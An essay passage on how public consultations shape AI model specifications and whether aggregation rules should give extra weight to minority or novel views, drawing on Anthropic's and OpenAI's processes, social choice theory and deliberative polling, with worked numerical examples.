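# Should public input on AI behaviour give extra weight to minority and novel views?

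## How public input becomes rules for a model, and where minority views drop out

A model specification is the set of rules an AI developer writes for how its model should behave. For a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the rules cover which requests to refuse, how to handle contested political questions, how blunt to be and how to format an answer. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override and which mostly forbid help with serious harm, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Because a default applies to everyone who never asks, a bad one can matter a good deal to the people it doesn't suit.

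The text affects the model through training. In Constitutional AI, the method behind Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the public, a grader model compares two possible answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a given principle. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers like the ones picked. One principle from that experiment was "Choose the response that least invades privacy." *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, points out that Anthropic's current constitution is a long explanatory document and no longer a list of such principles, but *Claude's Constitution* still describes the text as directly shaping what Claude does. However, OpenAI concedes that its own models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind edits to the document.

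Companies seek public input mainly because their own employees write these documents. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post from October 2023, Anthropic admitted that it had played an outsized role in choosing Claude's values because it wrote the constitution itself. OpenAI adds that a more intelligent model would not solve this problem, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. Value elicitation means asking people what they want or think is right in order to decide how a model should behave.

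A thousand people have far more opinions than a usable document can hold, so somebody has to leave most of them out. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many votes or ratings into one selection. The simplest is majority weighting, which counts every participant equally and keeps whatever the most people approve. It disadvantages minority views, meaning positions that a small share of participants hold, whether or not those people belong to a demographic minority. It also disadvantages novel views, which few or no others have voiced and most participants have therefore never considered. Such views also disappear at stages other than the count, and in the two best-documented processes much of the loss happens there.

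### Two processes, and what followed them

Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and the researchers kept the statements that reached a set level of agreement in both groups. They trained one small model on those statements and another on Anthropic's own constitution, then compared the two.

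For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 invented user requests on touchy subjects. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, gave their reasons, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own. They did not vote on rules. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec as written, and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers focused on the largest disagreements and used them to propose edits to the Spec. After internal review, the company adopted some of the edits and declined or postponed others.

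Neither company appears to have published a newer process in 2026 that lets the public propose rules or vote on them. OpenAI came nearest. In January, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller analysis of the criteria from the 2025 study and tested it on 982 people, 685 of them from the original pool, but they only ranked new answers. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

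Anthropic has consulted many more people since 2023, but not to tally their views. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. The research team writes in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* that it uses what it learns to change Claude's behaviour. The company has also consulted theologians and ethicists, according to Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote the January 2026 constitution and thank colleagues and outside reviewers. Consultation without a tally can bring in a view that almost nobody holds. Whether it does depends on whom the company invites and how its staff interpret the answers, and outsiders have little evidence to check this against. The two older processes are more useful here because their organisers published the steps.

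### Where a rare view drops out

Both processes pass through the same stages. The organisers recruit people, let them speak, decide who sees which statement, select statements, merge them into a text, and write that text into rules or training data. (A statement is one proposed rule or opinion that participants write, rate or vote on; in OpenAI's study the nearest equivalent was a criterion for a good answer.)

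Some views are lost when participants are chosen. If one adult in a thousand holds a view, a random sample of 1,002 has about a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. Quotas improve representation only on the traits they cover. Huang and colleagues balanced their sample by age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance it by race because they relied on their survey company's categories, and they did not balance it by disability. They also admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. They added this filter because participants in the pilots had got confused without it and written off-topic statements, but it excluded people who had no contact with chatbots, even though chatbots might affect them too. Anthropic had considered starting with affinity groups such as Black in AI and letting members bring in others,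 but settled on a representative sample as a manageable first step. OpenAI let people write their reasons in their own language but required them to read English, which the company lists as a source of selection bias.

People who do get in may find it hard to raise the point they came to make. On the modified Polis site, participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. This rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant extra work for anyone with a single unusual point to make. The average participant cast 34 votes, so many probably stopped soon after reaching the minimum. OpenAI controlled the agenda more tightly. Its staff chose the requests, drawing on a dozen principles already in the Spec, so anyone with a concern outside those principles had to attach it to a request about something else.

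Most of the cutting happened in moderation, which determined the statements participants saw and removed about three in four of the 1,127 on Polis. Many were duplicates or gibberish, so removing them excluded no one's view. Removing others took judgement. The Collective Intelligence Project, which moderated alone under criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand, removed statements that were infeasible or that concerned product capabilities rather than values, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. A moderator could easily class a request from blind users about the format of answers as a product capability.

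Thirty-four votes per participant could cover only about an eighth of the 275 statements that survived moderation. Even if every vote had gone to those statements, each would have received 139 on average, including one or two from a group making up 1 per cent of the sample. One or two votes are too few to show reliably what the group thought of a statement. On Polis, one person's good idea could at least win support from later participants who saw it. New ideas had less of a chance in OpenAI's design. Hitzig and colleagues note that no participant saw the criteria others had written in, so each of those criteria has only its author's rating.

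The organisers then select which statements to include. With Polis, they scored each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the two opinion groups, and the lowest score included was 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups therefore needed about 85 per cent approval in each, and one with 80 per cent in both scored 0.64 and was left out. The researchers chose the cutoff to match the size of Anthropic's own constitution, not on the basis of a theory of consent. They had counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, mainly because they trusted the training method to work on a document of familiar size.

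*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, because principles most participants chose would govern everyone. This objection seems to me too kind in one respect and unfair in another.

The larger group could not pass a rule alone. In the raw data the two groups had 708 and 386 members, and a statement failed if either group disliked it, so a bare majority was far from enough. This protection covered only the two groups that Polis found, and a minority too small or too scattered to form a third had none. Unfamiliar ideas were also at a disadvantage, because a vote of "pass / unsure" does not count as agreement and so lowers a statement's score.

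Few people will miss some of the excluded statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". The loss of two opposed statements is more instructive. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached consensus across the groups, so the public constitution includes neither answer to a question that clearly divided people. The published analysis also doesn't show whether disabled participants, for example, fared worse than others, because Huang and colleagues decided on privacy and ethical grounds not to break the votes down by demographic group.

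OpenAI also selected for agreement, working on preferences that the crowd shared and leaving disagreement among participants to future research. In one of its two methods for drafting edits, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the crowd's. An edit that matters to only a few raters can hardly change how closely the rankings match.

In its full version, the later *CoVal* analysis gives a criterion rated by only one person more relative weight than a plain sum of ratings would. It multiplies a criterion's average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 scores 10 × 1 = 10. A ready-made criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average also scores 5 × 2 = 10, whereas a plain sum would have given it 80.

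Much of that inclusiveness is lost when the organisers merge criteria. For the core version of the same data, Hitzig and colleagues combined overlapping criteria and kept at most four compatible ones per request, and they say the result often reflects the dominant perspectives in their pool. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes a criterion on the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice, and another on the patriarchal power dynamics behind it. The core list omits both. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

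Merging similar statements does not always hurt minorities. On Polis, three people independently grouped similar statements and settled their differences by consensus, so each idea counted once however many participants had submitted it. Anthropic notes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. But merging can lose a specific demand inside a general one. The public constitution contains a principle favouring responses that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which most people are happy to endorse, but the principle does not specify what form of answer a blind user needs.

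A view that survives the earlier stages can still drop out in the last one. Huang and colleagues reworded each statement to begin "Choose the response that…" and then trained on the same prompts they had used for Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic later said that reusing the prompts was probably a mistake, since some public principles may not have been relevant to any of them. A rule about disability, for example, does little in training if no prompt raises the subject. The researchers also did not rank the principles and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. At OpenAI, the last stage was an internal review in which staff weighed participants' preferences against safety policy and product plans. A proposal was less likely to be adopted if it affected a higher-level rule.

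### The 1,000-person example

An invented example isolates the effect of the counting. Suppose 1,000 people vote on five statements. Group A has 600 members, group B has 300, and group C has 100. Everyone in group C uses a screen reader, which is software that reads text aloud or sends it to a braille display. Everyone sees every statement and votes honestly, so none of the earlier losses occur.

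| Statement | A (600) | B (300) | C (100) | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: say when unsure | 90% | 80% | 70% | 850 |
| S2: a rule that A favours | 95% | 20% | 30% | 660 |
| S3: a rule that B favours | 25% | 90% | 40% | 460 |
| S4: give a plain-text version of every answer | 35% | 35% | 100% | 415 |
| S5: use images and rich layout by default | 90% | 90% | 5% | 815 |

If the developer keeps two rules, majority weighting picks S1 and S5. The model will then say when it is unsure and, by default, produce answers that members of C struggle to read. Only 5 of C's 100 members approve of S5. All 100 want S4, but it finishes last, so the developer would include it only by keeping all five rules.

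This can happen even if nobody in A or B wishes C any harm. An approval from someone who finds pictures pleasant counts as much as a refusal from someone who cannot use the answer, because the ballot doesn't record how much is at stake for each voter. S4 and S5 compete for a place even though they are compatible, since a model could offer both formats.

### Voice, votes and veto

Amplification means giving a view more than its numerical share of voice (being seen and discussed), votes (weight in the count) or veto (the power to block). People who argue about whether minorities should "count for more" often have different forms of amplification in mind, and in the example these lead to quite different results.

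Giving C extra voice might mean that every participant hears from a screen-reader user before voting. Each vote would still count equally, so the result would depend on persuasion. If S5 kept all its supporters, S4 would need 401 new ones among the 585 members of A and B who do not yet approve it. It would need fewer if the same conversation led some people to stop supporting S5.

Extra votes change the totals directly. If each ballot from C counts six times, S4 has 315 + 600 = 915 and S5 has 810 + 30 = 840, so S4 takes second place behind S1. At a weight of five, S4 still loses to S5, by 815 to 835. A weight of six is a large departure from one person, one vote, and whoever proposes it has to explain why C deserves it and some other hundred people do not.

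A veto lets C strike out S5. The second place then goes to S2, which has 660 approvals but lacks the support of 80 per cent of B and 70 per cent of C. C avoids a harmful rule but still doesn't get the one it needs, and B may be worse off than before.

The main mechanisms that people have proposed for helping minority and novel views differ both in what they hand out and in when they act:

| Mechanism | How it works | Stage | What it gives |
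|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative polling | Organisers survey a random sample before and after it reads balanced material, talks in small groups and questions experts | Recruiting and speaking | Voice |
| Novelty weighting | Organisers score or show statements partly by how rare, new or surprising they are | Deciding who sees what, sometimes selection | Voice, or votes if the novelty score enters the count |
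| Bridging-based ranking | Statements rank by their support across groups that usually disagree | Selection | A partial veto for each group the ranking recognises |
| Quadratic voting | Each person has a budget of credits, and v votes on one question cost v² credits | Selection | Votes, for those who care most |
| Justified representation | When organisers choose k statements, a large enough group with a shared preference does not go wholly unrepresented | Selection | Votes, as a claim to a place on the list |

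All five apply before anyone drafts the final text. If C got S4 included through any of them, an editor could still merge it into a general line about accessibility, and the developer could still train the model on prompts that never call for plain text.

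## Deciding whether a minority view should count for more

In the 1,000-person example, the plain-text rule S4 makes a two-rule list only if each ballot from the 100 screen-reader users in group C counts six times. The obvious objection is that this is unfair to the other 900 participants, and a well-known theorem supports that objection.

### What equal votes have in their favour

Political theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy, as *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, an economics paper, observes. The mathematician Kenneth May gave the idea an exact form. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a choice between two options and proved that simple majority rule is the only procedure that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of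 Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them these names:

- Universal domain: the procedure yields a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if voters swap ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and some voters move towards it, it wins.

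Counting C's ballots six times breaks anonymity. If a member of C who approves of S4 swaps ballots with a member of A who doesn't, S4 loses five points, even though the ballots themselves are the same. A high bar for inclusion breaks neutrality, because it favours leaving things out. Anthropic's 2023 experiment set such a bar, so it already did not meet neutrality, one of May's conditions.

The theorem covers only two options, whereas a developer choosing rules must select a limited number from hundreds of statements. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2006) extended the theorem to many options, but only for ballots on which each voter names a single favourite. The extension does not cover ballots on which people approve or reject each statement in turn.

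A deeper limit is that May's proof assumes anonymity, which stops the procedure from using any fact about voters other than their ballots. This protects well against favouritism, and it has no drawback when nothing else about the voters is relevant. But if it is relevant that some voters could not use the product at all under one of the options, ignoring that fact needs a justification that the theorem doesn't provide.

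### Losing every vote

The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks an equal say is just in itself, not just a means to good decisions, because people disagree about what justice requires and giving each of them an equal say treats them as equals in a way everyone can see. An equal say loses this value when the resulting decision clearly violates basic democratic or liberal rights. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) holds that equal votes also fail to treat people as equals when there is a persistent minority, meaning "a group of significant size that never or almost never gets its way". This usually happens when a society splits into separate groups with few preferences in common, so that one of them can always win without compromising. Members of the losing group can vote, but they cannot affect law or policy.

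Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, makes a similar argument against the kind of equality that May formalised. He argues that majority rule meets a set of formal conditions of equality, but that those conditions leave out the power people get from being in a larger group.

Even when everyone has one vote, a participant can lose repeatedly through either bad luck or exclusion. Suppose a developer holds votes on ten contested questions. A participant with an even chance of being on the winning side each time will lose all ten about once in a thousand (½ to the tenth power is 1/1,024). But if 90 per cent of participants form one bloc, 10 per cent form another, and the two disagree on every question, everyone in the smaller bloc will lose all ten votes and could have predicted it.

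*A Place at the Table, or the Whole Damn Dining Room?* (2018), a blog post about how far American politics should accommodate a faction of white voters on immigration, argues that nobody is entitled to a fixed share of democratic decisions. The blogger says that giving each faction its percentage would turn one political community into a loose association of several, and that anyone serious about democracy has to accept losing sometimes.

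That point holds for people who lose sometimes, and Christiano could agree with it, because his complaint concerns people who almost always lose. He asks that every significant group have some minimum of input rather than a set percentage, and he accepts that a democratic decision can be seriously unjust and still have authority.

This also means that a single exercise can rarely establish a complaint of persistent exclusion. In the example, majority weighting chose S1 and S5. C did badly, but 70 of its 100 members approve of S1. The average member of C approves of 0.75 of the two winning rules, compared with 1.8 in A and 1.7 in B. Showing persistent exclusion would require a record of many contested questions, broken down by group and preferably covering several rounds. Anthropic's experiment was published without a demographic breakdown, so it provides no such record for disabled people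 or ethnic minorities.

Christiano proposes giving the excluded group either partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. He has indigenous peoples in mind, but partial autonomy can be very easy to provide in a chatbot. If the developer offers a "plain text" setting, each member of C can switch it on without removing pictures for anyone in A or B. Amplification is then unnecessary, provided that the settings menu itself works with a screen reader. This option isn't available when one rule has to apply to everybody, as with OpenAI's hard rules on serious harm.

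### When one side has more to lose

A group that wins often may still lose the one vote that matters most to it. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey say equal votes are unsuitable in such cases, because "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". By stakes, they mean how differently the available options would affect a person's interests, so strong feelings alone don't entitle anyone to extra power. They think equal votes are suitable when stakes are roughly equal, as they believe is true of national elections. Christiano also says that an equal say suits people with equal stakes, so the disagreement is limited to cases where stakes clearly differ.

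Even members of a majority might want votes weighted by what people stand to gain or lose. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on three rules, and each group gains 5 from a different rule and loses 1 from each of the other two. Every rule fails by two groups to one, yet if all three had passed, every group would have been better off by 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. With weighted votes, each rule passes by 5 to 2. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use a known voting paradox of this type to argue for weights. The same problem can arise in any exercise that takes votes on one statement at a time, as Polis does.

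They also prove a general result about votes between two options, x and y. I(x) is how well off a person is under option x, and a chosen function f turns this into a moral value. If f rises ever more slowly, a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Each person's ballot gets the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. As long as people vote for their own interests, the option with the higher total of f across everybody always wins. This is because the weights behind x add up to what its supporters would gain, measured in f, if x were chosen over y, and the weights behind y add up to what everyone else would lose.

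Suppose S4 competes with S5, the rule on images and rich layout, for the last place on the list. Each person has a score from 0 to 100 for how well the chatbot serves them. Members of A and B score 100 under S5 and 81 under S4, while members of C score 0 under S5 and 100 under S4. Everyone votes for the rule that gives them the higher score, so S5 gets 900 votes and S4 gets 100.

| Choice of f | Weight of a ballot in A or B | Weight of a ballot in C | S5 | S4 |
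|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | 900 | 100 |
| f leaves the scores as they are | 100 − 81 = 19 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 17,100 | 10,000 |
| f is the square root | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 900 | 1,000 |

Everyone's interests are the same in the last two rows, but the winner is different. A ballot from C is worth about five of the others in one row and ten in the other. That difference comes entirely from a moral judgement about how much priority the worst-off deserve, which anyone who proposes weighting ballots by stakes still has to make.

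Brighouse and Fleurbaey also calculate new weights for every pair of options, so C's extra weight on answer formats gives C no extra say over how the model discusses elections.

#### Who sets the weights?

In the original count, whoever decided whether C's ballots had a weight of five or six would have chosen the rule. Christiano raises a more general version of this worry. If a majority might violate a minority's rights, he finds it hard to see how giving power to an even smaller minority would reliably prevent that. He thinks the need to win over people who disagree filters out the worst proposals, and a group with enough extra weight doesn't need to win them over. Supporters of weighted votes also disagree about the weights. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby accept the general idea but reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion and defend their own.

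Letting participants report their own stakes would take the decision away from the organisers, but it would reward exaggeration. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that any rule comparing the strength of different people's preferences has this problem. Giving each participant a limited number of voting credits is one way to discourage exaggeration. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have someone other than the participants judge the stakes, using a general view of what makes lives go well. They think this is often practicable, because people can know roughly how much an issue matters to a group before they know what the group wants. Organisers can tell without a survey that answer formats matter more to blind users than to others, though they may need one to learn which format blind users prefer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that once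 the weights are fixed, voters gain nothing by misreporting which option they favour.

The best reply to the worry about power is that designers also have power under equal counting. Anthropic and its partner already decided whom to recruit, which three-quarters of the statements to delete and where to put the cutoff. Each of those choices could determine whether a rule was adopted, and an explicit weight is at least easier to see. Tessler and colleagues describe the aggregation rule as a transparent lever that designers could set to amplify minority voices. A system can also amplify minority views without anybody setting a weight. Their example is the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that drafts statements for a group to agree on. It represented minority opinions proportionally at first but tended to overweight them after participants had criticised its drafts.

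Publishing the weight only partly solves the problem, because a developer could still have chosen it to get a convenient result. The developer would have much less room to do so if it had to state its criterion before anybody voted and then apply it to every group that qualified, including groups it found awkward. This would not guarantee that the public accepted the outcome.

#### Minority views that would hurt other people

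Some small groups want things that would harm others, such as a model that mocks a religion they dislike. Weighting by stakes counts this harm, because the people targeted have stakes too. If 100 people each gain 2 from such a rule and 50 people each lose 10, the rule fails because the total loss of 500 exceeds the total gain of 200, even though more people support the rule than are harmed by it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give people full control only over matters in which nobody else has a stake.

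The argument from persistent exclusion includes no check for harm. A group may lose every vote precisely because its proposals would injure people, and counting its defeats won't reveal that. Christiano holds that basic democratic and liberal rights limit what a majority may do. Those rights should limit a specially protected minority at least as much.

### Rare views that turn out to be right

Being excluded or having more at stake affects what people are owed, whether or not their opinions are correct. A separate reason to give a minority view extra weight is that it might correct an error by the majority.

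John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing minority opinions in 1859. If society silences an opinion that is true, it loses the chance to correct itself. If the opinion is false, people lose a challenge that reminds them why they believe the opposite. Mill thought it was more common for each side to have part of the truth, with the unpopular opinion supplying what the prevailing one leaves out. He also rejected the idea that truth always wins in the end. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down every time.

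Mill wanted minority opinions on open questions to be encouraged as well as tolerated, but his reasons concern discussion. They support giving dissenters a hearing, but they don't make a dissenter's vote worth more than anyone else's. He objected to suppressing opinions, and deleting a statement before anybody votes on it comes much closer to that than voting it down after people have seen and debated it. In the Polis experiment, his argument therefore applies mainly to moderation and to who saw which statement.

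Mill proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought they understood the issues better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that knowing more does not give anyone the right to represent other people's interests, and that experts should gain influence by persuading voters with reasons. The same reply applies to a lone participant who has noticed something everyone else has missed.

#### One reversal, and the trouble with examples

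Some views that are now almost universal were once rare. US approval of marriage between Black and White people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in July 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Approval was 20 per cent in 1968, the year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, and did not pass half until 1997, when it jumped from 48 to 64 per cent.

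The 1968 figure hides a large split. Approval was 17 per cent among White adults and 56 per cent among non-White adults, so a view that was unusual in the country as a whole already had a majority in the part of the population that the old laws had treated as inferior. Requiring agreement across groups would not have rescued it. Treat the two populations as if they were the two opinion groups in Anthropic's experiment, and the score is 0.17 × 0.56, or about 0.10, when the lowest score that got in was 0.723. (Polis forms its groups from voting patterns and not from race, so this is only an illustration.)

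Such examples are easy to pick afterwards. For each dissenter later proved right, many others have been forgotten, and most of them were wrong. In the same Gallup series, disapproval of these marriages fell from nearly universal in 1958 to at most 6 per cent of Americans in 2021. A rule that gave extra weight to opinions merely for being rare would have helped the right side in 1958 and the wrong side in 2021.

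#### Being wrong without knowing where

The philosopher Evan Williams offers an argument that doesn't depend on knowing which minority view is right. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two reasons to think that his own society is committing some grave, large-scale wrong without realising it. First, nearly every past society did so, often with a clear conscience. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Second, small chances of error add up. If you are 95 per cent sure that your society is not catastrophically wrong on each of fifteen independent issues, such as abortion, prisons and world poverty, the chance that it is not catastrophically wrong on any of them is 0.95 to the power 15, or about 46 per cent.

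The chance of at least one error depends on how the fifteen are related. It is only 5 per cent if either all of them occur or none do, and 15 × 5 = 75 per cent if no two can occur together. Williams points out that many of the candidates exclude each other, since a country cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently, and he regards his estimate as conservative.

Because of that same feature, the argument does not support extra votes for dissenters. Errors lie in opposite directions, so moving towards one minority often means moving away from another. A country might be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and there is no safe middle. The real mistake may also be one nobody has raised, in which case no existing minority view would correct it. Williams therefore recommends faster inquiry and institutions that can change course. He suggests that laws should lapse unless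 people who have lived under them renew them. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment of 1861, which would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Congress passed it, but the states never ratified it.

For a model specification, this is a reason to set review dates, to keep the statements that lost so that a later round can reconsider them, and to give new statements a hearing. Suppose that 200 rare statements come in and only two are truths that most people don't yet accept. Giving all 200 enough extra votes to pass would produce 198 bad rules. Suppose instead that each gets a proper discussion, which wins majority support for half of the good statements and one in fifty of the rest. About five would pass, and one of them would be good. That rate is still poor, but it is twenty times better than one in a hundred, and the developer can examine five statements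 far more carefully than 200. The numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on whether discussion actually separates good reasons from bad ones.

A minority view may not deserve extra weight. Giving a fringe claim the same space as a well-supported one can make a settled question look open. Williams notes that a large share of the public, and of legislators, reject what experts almost unanimously accept about evolution and climate change, and still believe the debunked link between childhood vaccines and autism. Someone could easily submit the statement "The AI should warn parents that vaccines cause autism". This is phrased as a rule, but it depends on a factual claim that research has already tested. Organisers can show it alongside that evidence and the number of people who support it, but they don't have to give it equal time, and certainly not extra votes. This is consistent with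 Mill's argument, because he wanted opinions to face refutation. Where experts disagree, as Williams says they do about moral theory, organisers have no consensus to show next to the statement, and they should be slower to treat it as fringe.

### Votes as evidence and votes as claims

Much of this disagreement comes from ambiguity about what a participant's vote is. It might be evidence about how a model should behave, like a juror's verdict on whether a defendant is guilty, or a claim to a share of control over something that will affect the voter.

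If votes are evidence of which view is right, Condorcet's jury theorem shows when to trust the majority. It assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, an opinion with 4 per cent support is almost certainly false, and giving it extra weight would be a mistake.

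The assumptions are fragile, though. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. And according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if everyone follows a few opinion leaders, the whole group is no more reliable than a handful of independent people. Americans in 1958 had hardly formed their opinions on interracial marriage independently, since many had grown up with the same laws and customs. The problem is worse with a novel statement, because most people voting on it have never thought about it before. So in the cases where amplifying a view is tempting, its rarity is weak evidence of whether it is true, and both organisers and participants have to look at the reasons behind it.

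If votes are claims, they don't have to be right to count. Members of C who want plain text are asking for an answer they can use, not revealing something about morality that A and B have missed. Their claim should be weighed by how many people make it and how much each has at stake. Majority rule leaves the fewest people on the losing side, but it produces the greatest total benefit only if everyone has the same amount to gain or lose. When stakes are unequal, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted rule does better.

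Which reading someone prefers depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks about them. Williams says he is writing for them, because a society can only be mistaken about morality if there is something to be mistaken about. Someone who thinks morality consists only of what individuals or societies accept can still find factual errors or inconsistencies in majority opinion. But they have much less reason to search rare views for hidden moral truths, so they will see votes mostly as claims.

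Realism doesn't require the other answer, however, because a realist may well believe that people's entitlement to a share of control is itself a moral truth. A developer can therefore leave the metaethics open and ask whether votes on each statement are claims to a share of control, judgments about what is right, or both. For S4 they are mainly claims. For a rule about whether a model should help someone plan an assisted death, they are both, since participants are judging what is right and some of them may one day ask for that help themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better-informed people might have more votes when everybody shares the same interests and differs only in knowledge. Once interests conflict, they want better-informed people to influence the outcome through discussion rather than extra votes. That seems the right rule when votes are both claims and judgments.

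### Name the reason first

Before amplifying a view, organisers should be able to say which of three reasons applies, because each supports a different remedy.

| Reason | What the organisers need to show | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The rule affects this group's interests much more than other people's, on evidence beyond the group's own ratings | More weight on that question, or individual control where nobody else is affected | More weight on other questions |
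| Persistent exclusion | The group has lost nearly every contested question over many votes | A guaranteed minimum, such as consultation rights, a place on the list or a setting of its own | Compensation for a single defeat |
| New information | Most participants have not considered the statement or the facts behind it | A hearing before the vote, and another vote later | Extra votes |

Group C has a strong case on stakes and probably on new information, since many people in A and B may never have heard how badly a screen reader handles a page full of images. It has not shown persistent exclusion. The organisers should begin with the hearing, which takes little effort and leaves every vote equal. If A and B still prefer S5 afterwards, a plain-text setting would meet C's claim while barely affecting them, and if that setting is impossible, the fallback is extra weight on this one question.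 The participant with the vaccine statement should get at most a hearing, with the evidence attached. When organisers cannot identify any of the three reasons for a view, they should count each of its supporters once.

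## Choosing who takes part and letting them deliberate

Deliberative polling is the best-developed way to get a neglected view heard before the vote. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it and now directs it at Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Deliberative polling avoids a weakness of ordinary polls, which ask people for an opinion on the spot even if they have never thought about the question.

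### From the first survey to the second

Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, has held several deliberative polls on AI with the Stanford lab and calls them Community Forums. Meta and Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the same basic procedure:

1. The organisers pick a topic, draft policy proposals and write briefing material with arguments for and against each one. An outside advisory committee checks the material.
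2. A polling company recruits a sample of the public, who answer a first survey.
3. Participants study the briefing and discuss the proposals by video in groups of eight to ten. Software runs the speaking queue, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes if someone is rude.
4. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers them in front of everybody. Group discussions and expert sessions alternate.
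5. Participants answer the survey again.
6. A control group answers both surveys but takes no part in anything else.

The control group matters because opinions can change without any discussion. In October 2023, American participants rated, from 0 to 10, a proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them. Their average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15, while the control group's fell from 5.14 to 4.77. Taking part therefore explains a drop of about 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 or so would probably have happened anyway.

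This procedure gives minority views extra attention during deliberation but no extra weight in the final survey. An argument that 2 per cent of people accept can fill half a page of the briefing, and the person who makes it gets the same turn to speak as everyone else. In the survey, that person's answer counts once, apart from small statistical corrections for factors such as age and education. However, participants rate proposals that the organisers wrote beforehand, whereas people using Polis, the platform in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, could submit their own.

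### Who is in the room

A small group will discuss a view only if somebody in it raises that view, and random selection often produces groups in which nobody holds it. If 10 per cent of the population hold a view, a random group of ten has nobody who holds it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. It has exactly one such person with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. Only about a quarter of groups have two or more. Meta's 2023 forum had 166 small groups, according to CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab. At these rates, about 58 of the groups would have had nobody with the view, and about 64 would have had only one person to argue for it.

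Rarer views may not be represented at all. A random panel of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by 1 per cent of people, and organisers need about 300 people to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Even a panel of 300 would have only about three such people, so at least 27 of its 30 groups would include none of them. Organisers can present the argument to everyone in the briefing, but only if they already know about it.

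Real samples are also less random than this arithmetic requires. For the American part of the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 4,082 people from an online panel that members choose to join. Of these, 1,357 were interested, the organisers invited 968, and 393 took part. YouGov then weighted the answers by gender, age, education and race. Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody measured, such as a dislike of talking to strangers on video for a weekend. Meta offers participants equipment, an internet connection and childcare if they need them, which removes some practical obstacles.

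#### Oversampling

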